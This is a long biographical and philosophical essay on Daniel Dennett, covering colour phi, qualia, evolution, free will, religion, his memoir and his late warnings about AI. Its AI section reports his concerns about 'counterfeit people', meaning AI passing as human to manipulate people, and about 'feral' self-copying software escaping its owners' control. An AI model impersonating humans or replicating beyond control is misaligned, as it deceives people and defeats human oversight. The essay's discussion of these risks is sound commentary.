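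The main evidence came from an experiment on "colour phi". If two spots of light flash close together in quick succession, people see one spot moving. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours, and Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it in 1976. *The Logic of Appearance* summarises the version Dennett described, in which a red spot flashed, then a green spot to one side, then the red spot again. Each flash lasted about 150 milliseconds, with a gap of about 50 milliseconds between flashes. Viewers reported a single spot that moved across and back, changing abruptly from red to green about halfway over.

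This is puzzling because viewers seem to see the spot turn green before it finishes moving, yet the brain cannot register green until the green light reaches the eye, about 200 milliseconds after the red spot first appears. Dennett and Kinsbourne considered two explanations that keep the theater. On the first, the brain delays awareness of the red spot until the green one has arrived, then adds the movement between them before the viewer becomes conscious of the sequence. They called this Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, because the false event is staged in advance. On the second, the viewer is conscious of two stationary spots, but a false memory of movement almost immediately replaces the memory of that experience. They called this Orwellian, after the officials in George Orwell's *1984* who rewrite history.

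A button test can't decide between the two explanations. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected viewers who were told to press a button as soon as they saw red to press it just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed. That would seem to rule out a delay and so favour the Orwellian explanation, but a defender of the Stalinesque one can say that the viewers pressed the button unconsciously, before the edited version of events reached consciousness. The viewers' reports can't settle it either, because they would say and remember the same things in both cases. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that the two explanations differ only in words, because both describe the same events in the brain and disagree only about where to draw a line between what happens before and after consciousness, when no such line exists.

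On the multiple drafts model, the brain does not need to invent the missing images of the movement. It only needs some process to produce the judgment that a spot moved and changed colour. Dennett and Kinsbourne compared the brain to the British Empire before the telegraph. In January 1815, British soldiers died at the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days after a truce was signed in Belgium. A commander in Calcutta might have heard about the battle before the truce, but he could work out the right order from the dates on the letters, without receiving the news again in that order. Similarly, the order in which signals reach various parts of the brain need not match the order in which events seem to happen.

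An obvious reply is that an experience could occur at a definite time even if nobody could discover when. Dennett answered that the account is complete once we know when each brain process happened and what it affected. In *Interview with Daniel Dennett* (2019), he told Henry Shevlin that the question was like asking for the exact moment when one species became two. Biologists often can't tell that a species has split until many generations later. The split is real, but any precise date for it would be arbitrary.

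Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, found a similar effect in a simple simulated neural network that they had not trained to produce it. They suggested that the illusion may be an ordinary by-product of how networks process signals, with no special connection to consciousness. They also objected that if perception is physical, some brain activity must at some point correspond to what the viewer sees. Dennett could accept that, since he thought some process produced a judgement about the moving spot. He denied only that the timing of that judgement must determine the moment of experience. The network result still weakens colour phi as evidence for any particular theory of consciousness.

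### The case against qualia

If there is no Cartesian theater, there is nowhere for qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, to appear. Dennett had doubted the existence of qualia since Harvard, and he made his fullest case against them in *Quining Qualia* (1988). The title comes from his joke dictionary of philosophers' names, in which "to quine" means to deny resolutely the existence of something real or significant.

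Dennett granted that the way things taste seems familiar. Orange juice is sweet at the first sip, less sweet after pancakes and maple syrup, and back to normal after some coffee. He disputed the further idea that each taste has an intrinsic quality that is private, impossible to describe and directly known to the person who has it. To test that idea, he imagined two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have both stopped enjoying their company's coffee after years in the job. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever, but he no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says he would still like the old taste, but his taste buds have changed and he no longer gets it.

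If qualia exist and people know them directly, each man should be able to tell whether his have changed. But neither can tell by introspection, because Chase may be misremembering how the coffee used to taste, and Sanborn may have changed his standards without noticing. Physiologists might find evidence in their tongues and brains, but then the men would lack the special knowledge that made qualia seem different from everything else. Dennett concluded that nothing has the properties philosophers ascribe to qualia. Someone who believes in qualia can reply that the tasters' problem is with memory, and that each man still knows how the coffee tastes now. The example therefore does more to undermine the claim that we know our qualia infallibly than the claim that we have any.

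The philosopher John Searle thought Dennett's theory of consciousness absurd. In *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1995), a review of several books, he asked readers to pinch their forearms. The pinch sends signals to the brain, it hurts, and it leaves the person disposed to say that it hurt. According to Searle, Dennett accounted for the signals and the disposition but left out the pain, and so "denies the existence of the data" that a theory of consciousness should explain.

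Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that consciousness would remain a mystery until someone showed that some "dead obvious intuition" about it was false. He suggested the intuition that we know what we are talking about when we refer to *that feeling*. He proposed that scientists treat people's reports as evidence of how things seem to them, without assuming that the reports are correct, and claimed that consciousness researchers already did this. Searle answered that space and time may differ from how they appear, so people can be wrong about them, but that with consciousness "the appearance is the reality". He also accused Dennett of assuming that nothing exists unless scientists can verify it from the outside.

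In *The Consciousness Deniers* (The New York Review of Books, 2018), Galen Strawson called the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim ever made. He argued that if people seem to have experiences, they do, because the seeming is itself an experience. He also wrote that if Dennett were right, nobody had ever really suffered. In the exchange printed as *Magic, Illusions, and Zombies* (2018), Dennett replied that Strawson had misrepresented him, and that he denied conscious experience only in the sense Strawson insisted on, which involved direct acquaintance with qualia. *An Epitaph for Daniel Dennett, Philosopher of Consciousness*, a hostile obituary essay in Scientific American, concedes that he never flatly said that consciousness doesn't exist.

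Dennett held that consciousness is real but is not what we take it to be. He explained this to Shevlin by comparing consciousness to a smartphone screen. The icons let people easily use a machine whose workings they don't understand, and the apps really work, though nothing inside the phone looks like an icon. Similarly, people benefit from a simplified picture of what their own brains are doing. Dennett acknowledged that the comparison is flawed, because a phone has a user looking at the screen and the brain does not. In the brain, many separate processes have to do the user's work. He thought nothing was worse than suffering, but that calling it intrinsically awful explained nothing. He suggested that it is bad because it intrudes on people and stops them from doing, thinking about and enjoying what they want.

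The dispute is about what "seeming" is. For Searle and Strawson, it is already a felt experience, so an illusion of consciousness would be a case of consciousness. Dennett thought that something seems red to us when we judge it to be red and react accordingly, and that the judgement needs no extra feeling to accompany it. Each side's argument works only for people who already accept its account of seeming. Dennett had the harder task, as he admitted, because almost everybody finds his account incredible at first.

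### Design without a designer

*Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) applies the same approach to living things. Dennett argued that natural selection is an algorithm, a procedure that reliably gives a result even if whoever carries it out doesn't know why it works. A child can do long division, for example, without understanding it. In natural selection, organisms vary, they pass on many of their differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. These mindless steps can produce an eye if they are repeated for long enough. Dennett called such explanations "cranes", because they lift things from the ground up. He contrasted them with "skyhooks", imaginary devices that hang from nothing, and accused several eminent thinkers of wanting a skyhook to explain the human mind.

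One of them was Gould. Dennett had relied on him as his main guide to evolution until he read more widely and decided that Gould misrepresented the theories he opposed. He attended Gould's seminar at Harvard, tried in private to persuade him to be fairer, and eventually couldn't bear to keep going. In the book he criticised Gould's work at length, including a famous 1979 paper written with the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Gould and Lewontin pointed to the curved triangular spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which look as if somebody designed them for the mosaics that fill them. They argued that the spaces are a by-product of setting a dome on arches, and that biologists too often mistake by-products for adaptations. Dennett answered that the builders could have filled the corners in other ways, and had good reason to choose smooth surfaces that suited mosaics.

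Gould responded in 1997 with a long article in The New York Review of Books, "Darwinian Fundamentalism", in which he called Dennett "Dawkins's lapdog". He accused both men of explaining nearly everything in evolution by natural selection, when Darwin himself had called it the main but not the only cause of change. Gould listed others, including by-products, random genetic change and mass extinctions that wipe out well-adapted species through bad luck. Dennett replied that this was a caricature, since no serious Darwinian denied that such things happen. He claimed only that selection alone can build complicated, useful structures, and Gould had no rival theory of how they arise. But Gould's warning still matters in deciding whether a particular trait is a useful structure at all, and Dennett's habit of asking what a thing is for makes it easy to assume that the trait has a use.

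In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett argued that words, tunes and customs also evolve as people copy them, often without anyone understanding why the successful ones work. He held that understanding comes late and grows out of many layers of "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, has a good reason to roll the other eggs out of the nest but does not understand it.

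### Free will worth wanting

Dennett was a compatibilist, which means he thought people could have free will even if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he argued that people fear determinism because they imagine it as a jailer or a puppeteer. A puppeteer watches the puppet and adjusts the strings to get what he wants, but the past has no goals and can't respond to what people do. In Dennett's view, the free will worth wanting is the ability to foresee consequences, weigh reasons and learn from mistakes, and a deterministic creature can have that ability.

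*Freedom Evolves* (2003) explains how such abilities could have evolved and includes a new treatment of determinism, which Dennett developed with the pianist and philosopher Christopher Taylor. They asked what we mean when we say that a golfer who missed a short putt could have holed it. If we replayed a deterministic world from exactly the same state, he would miss every time. But we judge his ability by whether he holes similar putts when conditions vary a little, so the exact replay is irrelevant to it. Dennett and Taylor held that this ordinary sense of "could have" is the one that matters.

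The philosopher Robert Kane thought Dennett's account of free will was inadequate. He argued that people are ultimately responsible for what they do only if they are at least partly responsible for the characters from which they act. If determinism is true, the causes of anyone's character go back to before their birth. Kane therefore held that a free life must include some choices that nothing settles in advance, made when a person is torn. In one of his examples, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault and has to decide whether to stop. On his view, indeterminism in her brain leaves both outcomes open, and whichever she chooses, she has reasons for it and helps form her own character.

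Dennett took Kane's theory more seriously than others of its kind and gave it a chapter. He objected that nobody, including the businesswoman, could tell whether her brain used genuine chance or a deterministic process that merely looked random, so it was hard to see why her responsibility should depend on the difference. He also compared Kane's demand to a bad argument about mammals. According to that argument, every mammal has a mammal mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, so there must have been a first one. But the first one would also have needed a mammal mother, so there are no mammals. The mistake is to assume a sharp starting point. Dennett thought that responsibility, like mammals, appeared gradually. This shows that a responsible adult could develop from an infant who was responsible for nothing. Kane could still ask whether what develops is enough to make people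 deserve blame, which the comparison does not settle.

### Religion as a natural phenomenon

Dennett's 2003 newspaper article about being an atheist brought him thousands of letters and emails. Most were friendly, but he also received a significant amount of hate mail and death threats. Many readers urged him to write more about religion, and he put his other projects aside for two years to write *Breaking the Spell* (2006). He wanted scientists to study religion as they would any other human activity, by asking where it came from, why it spreads and what good or harm it does. He said he had no interest in going over the arguments against God's existence.

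Dennett's own suggestions about religion drew on his earlier books. He suggested that people take the intentional stance so readily that they see an agent behind a storm or a rustle in the bushes, and that a few of these imagined agents are memorable enough for others to pass on. Over generations, the stories people like to repeat crowd out the rest, and eventually priests take charge of them and deliberately improve them. Dennett also described "belief in belief", the conviction that faith is good for people and deserves protection, which someone can hold without believing in God.

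Leon Wieseltier, reviewing the book for the New York Times, objected that describing a belief's origins cannot refute it. He was right, but Dennett had not set out to refute belief in God. It is better to ask whether his evolutionary account is true, and he offered it as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

The book made him one of the "Four Horsemen" of the New Atheism, with Dawkins, Sam Harris and Christopher Hitchens. People often told him his was the least offensive of their books. He agreed that his tone and aims were different, but said he had almost no substantive disagreements with the other three. He also campaigned for American schools to teach every child about the world's religions, because he thought fanaticism depended on keeping the young ignorant.

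### Writing to be overheard

Dennett wrote most of these books for the general public, but he said that such readers were "not my real target". He was writing for the experts who would "overhear". He had tried this in his 1983 John Locke Lectures at Oxford, on which he based *Elbow Room*. At earlier series he had attended, a visiting American would read out highly technical lectures, and the audience would halve every week until the organisers had to round up graduate students to fill some of the seats. Dennett made his lectures easy enough for non-philosophers, and all six were standing room only.

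An eminent Oxford philosopher was overheard on the way out saying he was damned if he could learn anything from a man who drew such crowds as Dennett. Dennett thought this attitude spread among philosophers as his readership grew. His way of arguing may also have lost him some sympathy. Searle had complained that *Consciousness Explained* hid its real conclusions for hundreds of pages. Dennett called this "nonsense" and pointed to a warning near the beginning, but he had answered the same complaint from another critic with "Exactly! That was my strategy". His reason was that stating his conclusions at the outset would have provoked an outcry.

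He took comfort in thinking that undergraduates read his books before graduate school could put them off. Philosophers who ignored his arguments still used his vocabulary, often without mentioning him. One such term was "intuition pump", his name for a thought experiment that draws out a strong gut reaction.

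## What did he do after retiring, and how has he been remembered?

Within a year of retiring from Tufts, Dennett had published a memoir and was putting almost all his energy into warning people about artificial intelligence.

### *I've Been Thinking*

The memoir came out in October 2023 and begins with a medical emergency. According to a starred review in Kirkus Reviews, Dennett's aorta tore in 2006 and he needed nine hours of surgery. To protect him from small strokes, the surgeons reversed the flow of blood to his brain and flushed out debris, so he could say they had literally brainwashed him. When some friends told him they had prayed for him, he replied in an essay, "Thank Goodness!", that he had forgiven them and owed his thanks to people rather than to God. *On and Off in Life and Death* (Blog of the APA, 2024) calls the memoir "big-hearted" and divides it into his childhood, meetings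 with other minds, adventures in thought, and fights with other academics.

Dennett told Julian Baggini, who reviewed the book for Prospect, that he wanted to collect his stories of how he had figured things out and to suggest that this was a better way of doing philosophy. In the book, he says it is about "how I became such a good thinker". He described philosophy to Tufts Now as a practical discipline of repairing "the shoddy carpentry that you do when you think".

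Most of his tools are working habits. One is to find clever people who will listen carefully and ask good questions. He told Baggini that even Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, could not honestly have believed he had a proof until his rivals agreed. Another is to leave a stubborn problem alone for a while. He quoted Kinsbourne's saying that things are difficult only because something simpler and more attractive is in the way. He did much of this on a tractor at his farm in Maine, and called it "tillosophy". He had also been a sculptor, and he liked to rough out an idea and look at it from several sides before defining anything. A life story can't show how much of his success came from these habits and how much from luck. Dennett also credited luck, and said somebody with a stronger character could have done much more.

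He also devoted a section to people he called academic bullies, who humiliate their opponents or misrepresent their work, and can end careers. Because Dennett didn't depend on foundation grants, he thought he could safely say in public what others said only in the bar late at night. In a New Statesman review, *What Daniel Dennett gets wrong*, Nagel (2023) reports that he named four: Gould, Searle, Fodor and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. Baggini adds the journalist Andrew Brown. Dennett's rules for arguing fairly, such as trying to understand an opponent's point of view, are sensible. But readers hear only his side of these quarrels, and Gould, Edelman and Fodor had died before the book appeared.

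Several reviewers of the memoir complained of Dennett's vanity. Tufts University's *Reviews, interviews, and videos* lists Stuart Jeffries's review in the Observer under the headline "An engaging, vexing memoir with a humility bypass". Bryan Appleyard's review in The Sunday Times was headed "A masterclass in vanity". In the London Review of Books, Gomes noticed that Dennett claimed to enjoy seeing philosophers rediscover his ideas without crediting him, yet kept claiming credit for them. Dennett had expected the charge, and quoted the philosopher Don Ross's remark that "Dan believes modesty is a virtue to be reserved for special occasions". Nigel Warburton recommended the book in the Times Literary Supplement partly because Dennett also revealed his doubts, worries and unresolved questions.

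Baggini thought there were too many indulgent anecdotes, such as those about hang-gliding and recording a song, but forgave them because he thought Dennett's way of living had shaped his way of thinking. Jacobin's *Daniel Dennett’s Dead-End Social Darwinism* was less forgiving about the restaurant tips and the infatuation with Cameron Diaz, and accused Dennett of pettily settling scores. It also says that he spent fifty years marketing a version of social Darwinism, whose main tenet it takes to be that adaptation leads to progress. That is hard to reconcile with his last public campaign, which was about how evolution might destroy civilisation.

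In her Philosophy Now review, *I've Been Thinking by Daniel Dennett*, O'Grady enjoyed Dennett's exuberance and curiosity but got little sense of his wife as a person, despite her many entries in the index. She wondered whether his habit of viewing people as "virtual computers" suited a memoir, but allowed that he might just have been reticent. Reticence seems the better explanation, since she found his stories about friends, farmers and his own children pungent and amusing.

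Nagel liked the memoir's account of Dennett's life but rejected its philosophy. He wrote that when he bites into a chocolate bar, he is directly aware of a pleasant taste, and that only a philosopher could persuade himself that this awareness is merely a set of beliefs. Dennett argues in the memoir that once scientists have explained all of a person's behaviour, inner and outer, the only thing left to explain is why some people dislike the explanation. This didn't persuade Nagel, but he noted that Dennett ends by asking "What if I'm wrong?", and admitted that he didn't know the right answer himself.

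### Counterfeit people

Dennett had long been relaxed about the prospect of very powerful AI. In *The Singularity* (2015), he wrote that the idea of machines surpassing their creators and taking over the world had the earmarks of an urban legend. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he estimated that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every kind of thinking, was at least fifty years away. He thought the real danger was that people would overrate their tools and trust them with decisions the tools weren't fit to make.

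Dennett told Tufts Now in 2023 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had taken him by surprise. He was less worried about jobs or warfare than about trust. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, which The Atlantic published on 16 May 2023, he argued that anyone could now use AI to make fake people who pass for real online. Societies have always punished counterfeiters of money harshly because they undermine trust, and he thought counterfeit people were far more dangerous. We take the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and he thought this "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* excerpts his political argument that counterfeit people would play on our fears and talk us into policies that left us open to still more manipulation, or we would stop paying attention altogether. In either case,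 democracy would lose the informed consent it depends on.

He also feared that nobody would be able to control these systems because, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce. Software copies itself accurately and mutates very fast, and he told Tufts Now that anything with those two properties evolves. The versions that spread best may not be good for us. Darwin had pointed out that people domesticate a species by controlling its reproduction. Rats and bedbugs live among us without that control, and feral pigs descend from animals that escaped it. Dennett believed that feral software already existed, and he cited recent experiments as evidence that programs could copy other programs without human involvement. But a company that decides which programs to copy still controls their reproduction, so the comparison with feral pigs fits only software that has escaped its owners.

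Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along. He modeled enforcement on the EURion constellation, a pattern printed on most of the world's banknotes to protect them from forgery. AI companies would put a similar watermark in their products, and makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that warned people of a fake. He called for "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the watermarks. He also wanted strict liability for AI companies, so nobody would have to prove negligence or evil intent.

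On 3 November 2023 he announced on a Tufts University website that he had signed the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*, which proposes global limits on the computing power used to train a model, a shared safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2015 he had been more sceptical, writing that the idea of AI surpassing humans and taking over the world had the earmarks of an urban legend.

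The philosopher Eric Schliesser, a former student who had commented on a draft of the Atlantic essay, took the danger seriously but questioned the comparison with money. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) argued that forgery had mainly hurt rulers, who needed to control the currency in which they collected taxes, and that countries stopped executing forgers as power passed to parliaments. He also warned that fear of fakes could lead to a surveillance society.

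Bayne thought the essay gave reasons to doubt Dennett's theory of belief. If a system has beliefs whenever the intentional stance works on it, a convincing chatbot seems to have them too, so it is unclear what makes it a counterfeit. One commenter at Daily Nous answered that Dennett was worried about counterfeit people and had never held that everything with beliefs is a person. Schliesser traced this distinction between having beliefs and being a person to Dennett's 1971 paper. The distinction removes the contradiction, because a chatbot could have beliefs of a sort and still be a fake person.

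### How colleagues judged him

Dennett died at Maine Medical Center in Portland, Maine, on 19 April 2024, aged 82. The cause was complications of interstitial lung disease, according to Publishers Weekly's *Daniel C. Dennett, Philosopher and Bestselling Author, Dies at 82*.

In Nautilus' *I Never Stopped Learning from Daniel Dennett* (2024), the neuroscientist Anil Seth remembered how generous Dennett was with criticism. After Seth gave a TED talk, Dennett tweeted, "Almost perfect but not quite." Seth had called conscious experience an "inner movie", which brings back the Cartesian theater. Seth had rejected that idea years earlier under Dennett's influence, and realised that he still hadn't fully absorbed the lesson. During the pandemic he asked Dennett to endorse his book *Being You*. Dennett no longer wrote endorsements, but he assigned the draft to his class at Tufts and went through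 every chapter with Seth and the students over Zoom.

In a Scientific American essay, the science journalist John Horgan described Dennett's death as the end of an era of "swaggering, know-it-all scientism". He argued that Dennett had an unhealthy aversion to mysteries because he feared superstition would survive as long as they did, and that this aversion drove him to unsound views about consciousness. Horgan may have been right about Dennett's motive, but it is not evidence against those views. Horgan also credited Dennett with making him doubt himself.

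Bayne found Dennett's later account of consciousness vague. Dennett compared consciousness to fame, arguing that a thought becomes conscious when it gains enough influence over the rest of the brain, and that there is no exact point at which this happens. Bayne could not tell whether Dennett expected scientists to replace the comparison with something precise, or thought they had no more use for the word "consciousness" than botanists have for "weed". He suspected that Dennett never settled the question.

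Gomes asked why Dennett needed to reconcile our everyday picture of the mind with the scientific one. Physicists don't mention beliefs, but nothing in physics rules them out. Gomes thought Dennett had assumed that whatever doesn't fit into science must be supernatural. His objection is fairly persuasive about beliefs but less so about pain, since doctors who treat pain need to know how the feeling is connected to the nerves.

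In a letter to the London Review of Books, Strawson repeated his charge that Dennett denied consciousness and called him a "false naturalist" for it. Strawson defended panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present in all matter, and argued that it is compatible with physics. Gomes replied that Strawson and Dennett were closer than Strawson thought, since both judged a theory of mind by whether it could be reconciled with science.

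In 2025 Tufts's brain research consortium became the Dennett Consortium, and on 14 October the university held a symposium in his honour. Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* reports that the philosopher David Chalmers, who had disagreed with him for decades, called it "an honor to be his adversary". Brian Epstein, a colleague in the Tufts philosophy department, said that many assumptions now common in philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and AI came from Dennett, even if people didn't realise it. Seth thought his most significant legacy might be bringing philosophy and science together, a view close to the one Bayne had disputed. The biologist Michael Levin recalled that, as Dennett's student, he had nervously told him he wanted to write a paper defending dualism. Dennett hated the idea but told him he should absolutely do it, and helped him make the best case he could.

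The speakers disagreed about whether machines could be conscious. Chalmers thought current language models probably weren't, but saw a significant chance of conscious ones within five or ten years. Seth was more doubtful. He pointed out that hardly anyone thinks AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although it is built in much the same way as a chatbot. He concluded that people are swayed by the chatbot's use of language. His argument explains why people might be wrong to think chatbots are conscious, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and Seth did not rule out conscious AI. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz said that language models lack the self-sustaining internal activity he considered necessary for awareness.

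They agreed more on Dennett's warning. Chalmers said that being able to build such systems doesn't mean we should. Felipe De Brigard, a former student of Dennett's who studies memory and imagination, thought people could no longer detect AI deception and hoped they would go back to meeting in person.

The night before the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023, Dennett sent him the manuscript of the Atlantic essay. Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, called for a federal law like the one Dennett had proposed, writing that Dennett "was right then" and that the need had become urgent. He described a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a scam that used a fake video of Mark Carney, and an AI agent that could telephone people and pretend to be human. Marcus wants to stop chatbots from using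 the first person, and to ban deepfakes of living people without their consent, except for obvious parody. His examples support Dennett's fear of impersonation, but they involve people using AI to commit fraud, rather than software that has evolved beyond anyone's control.
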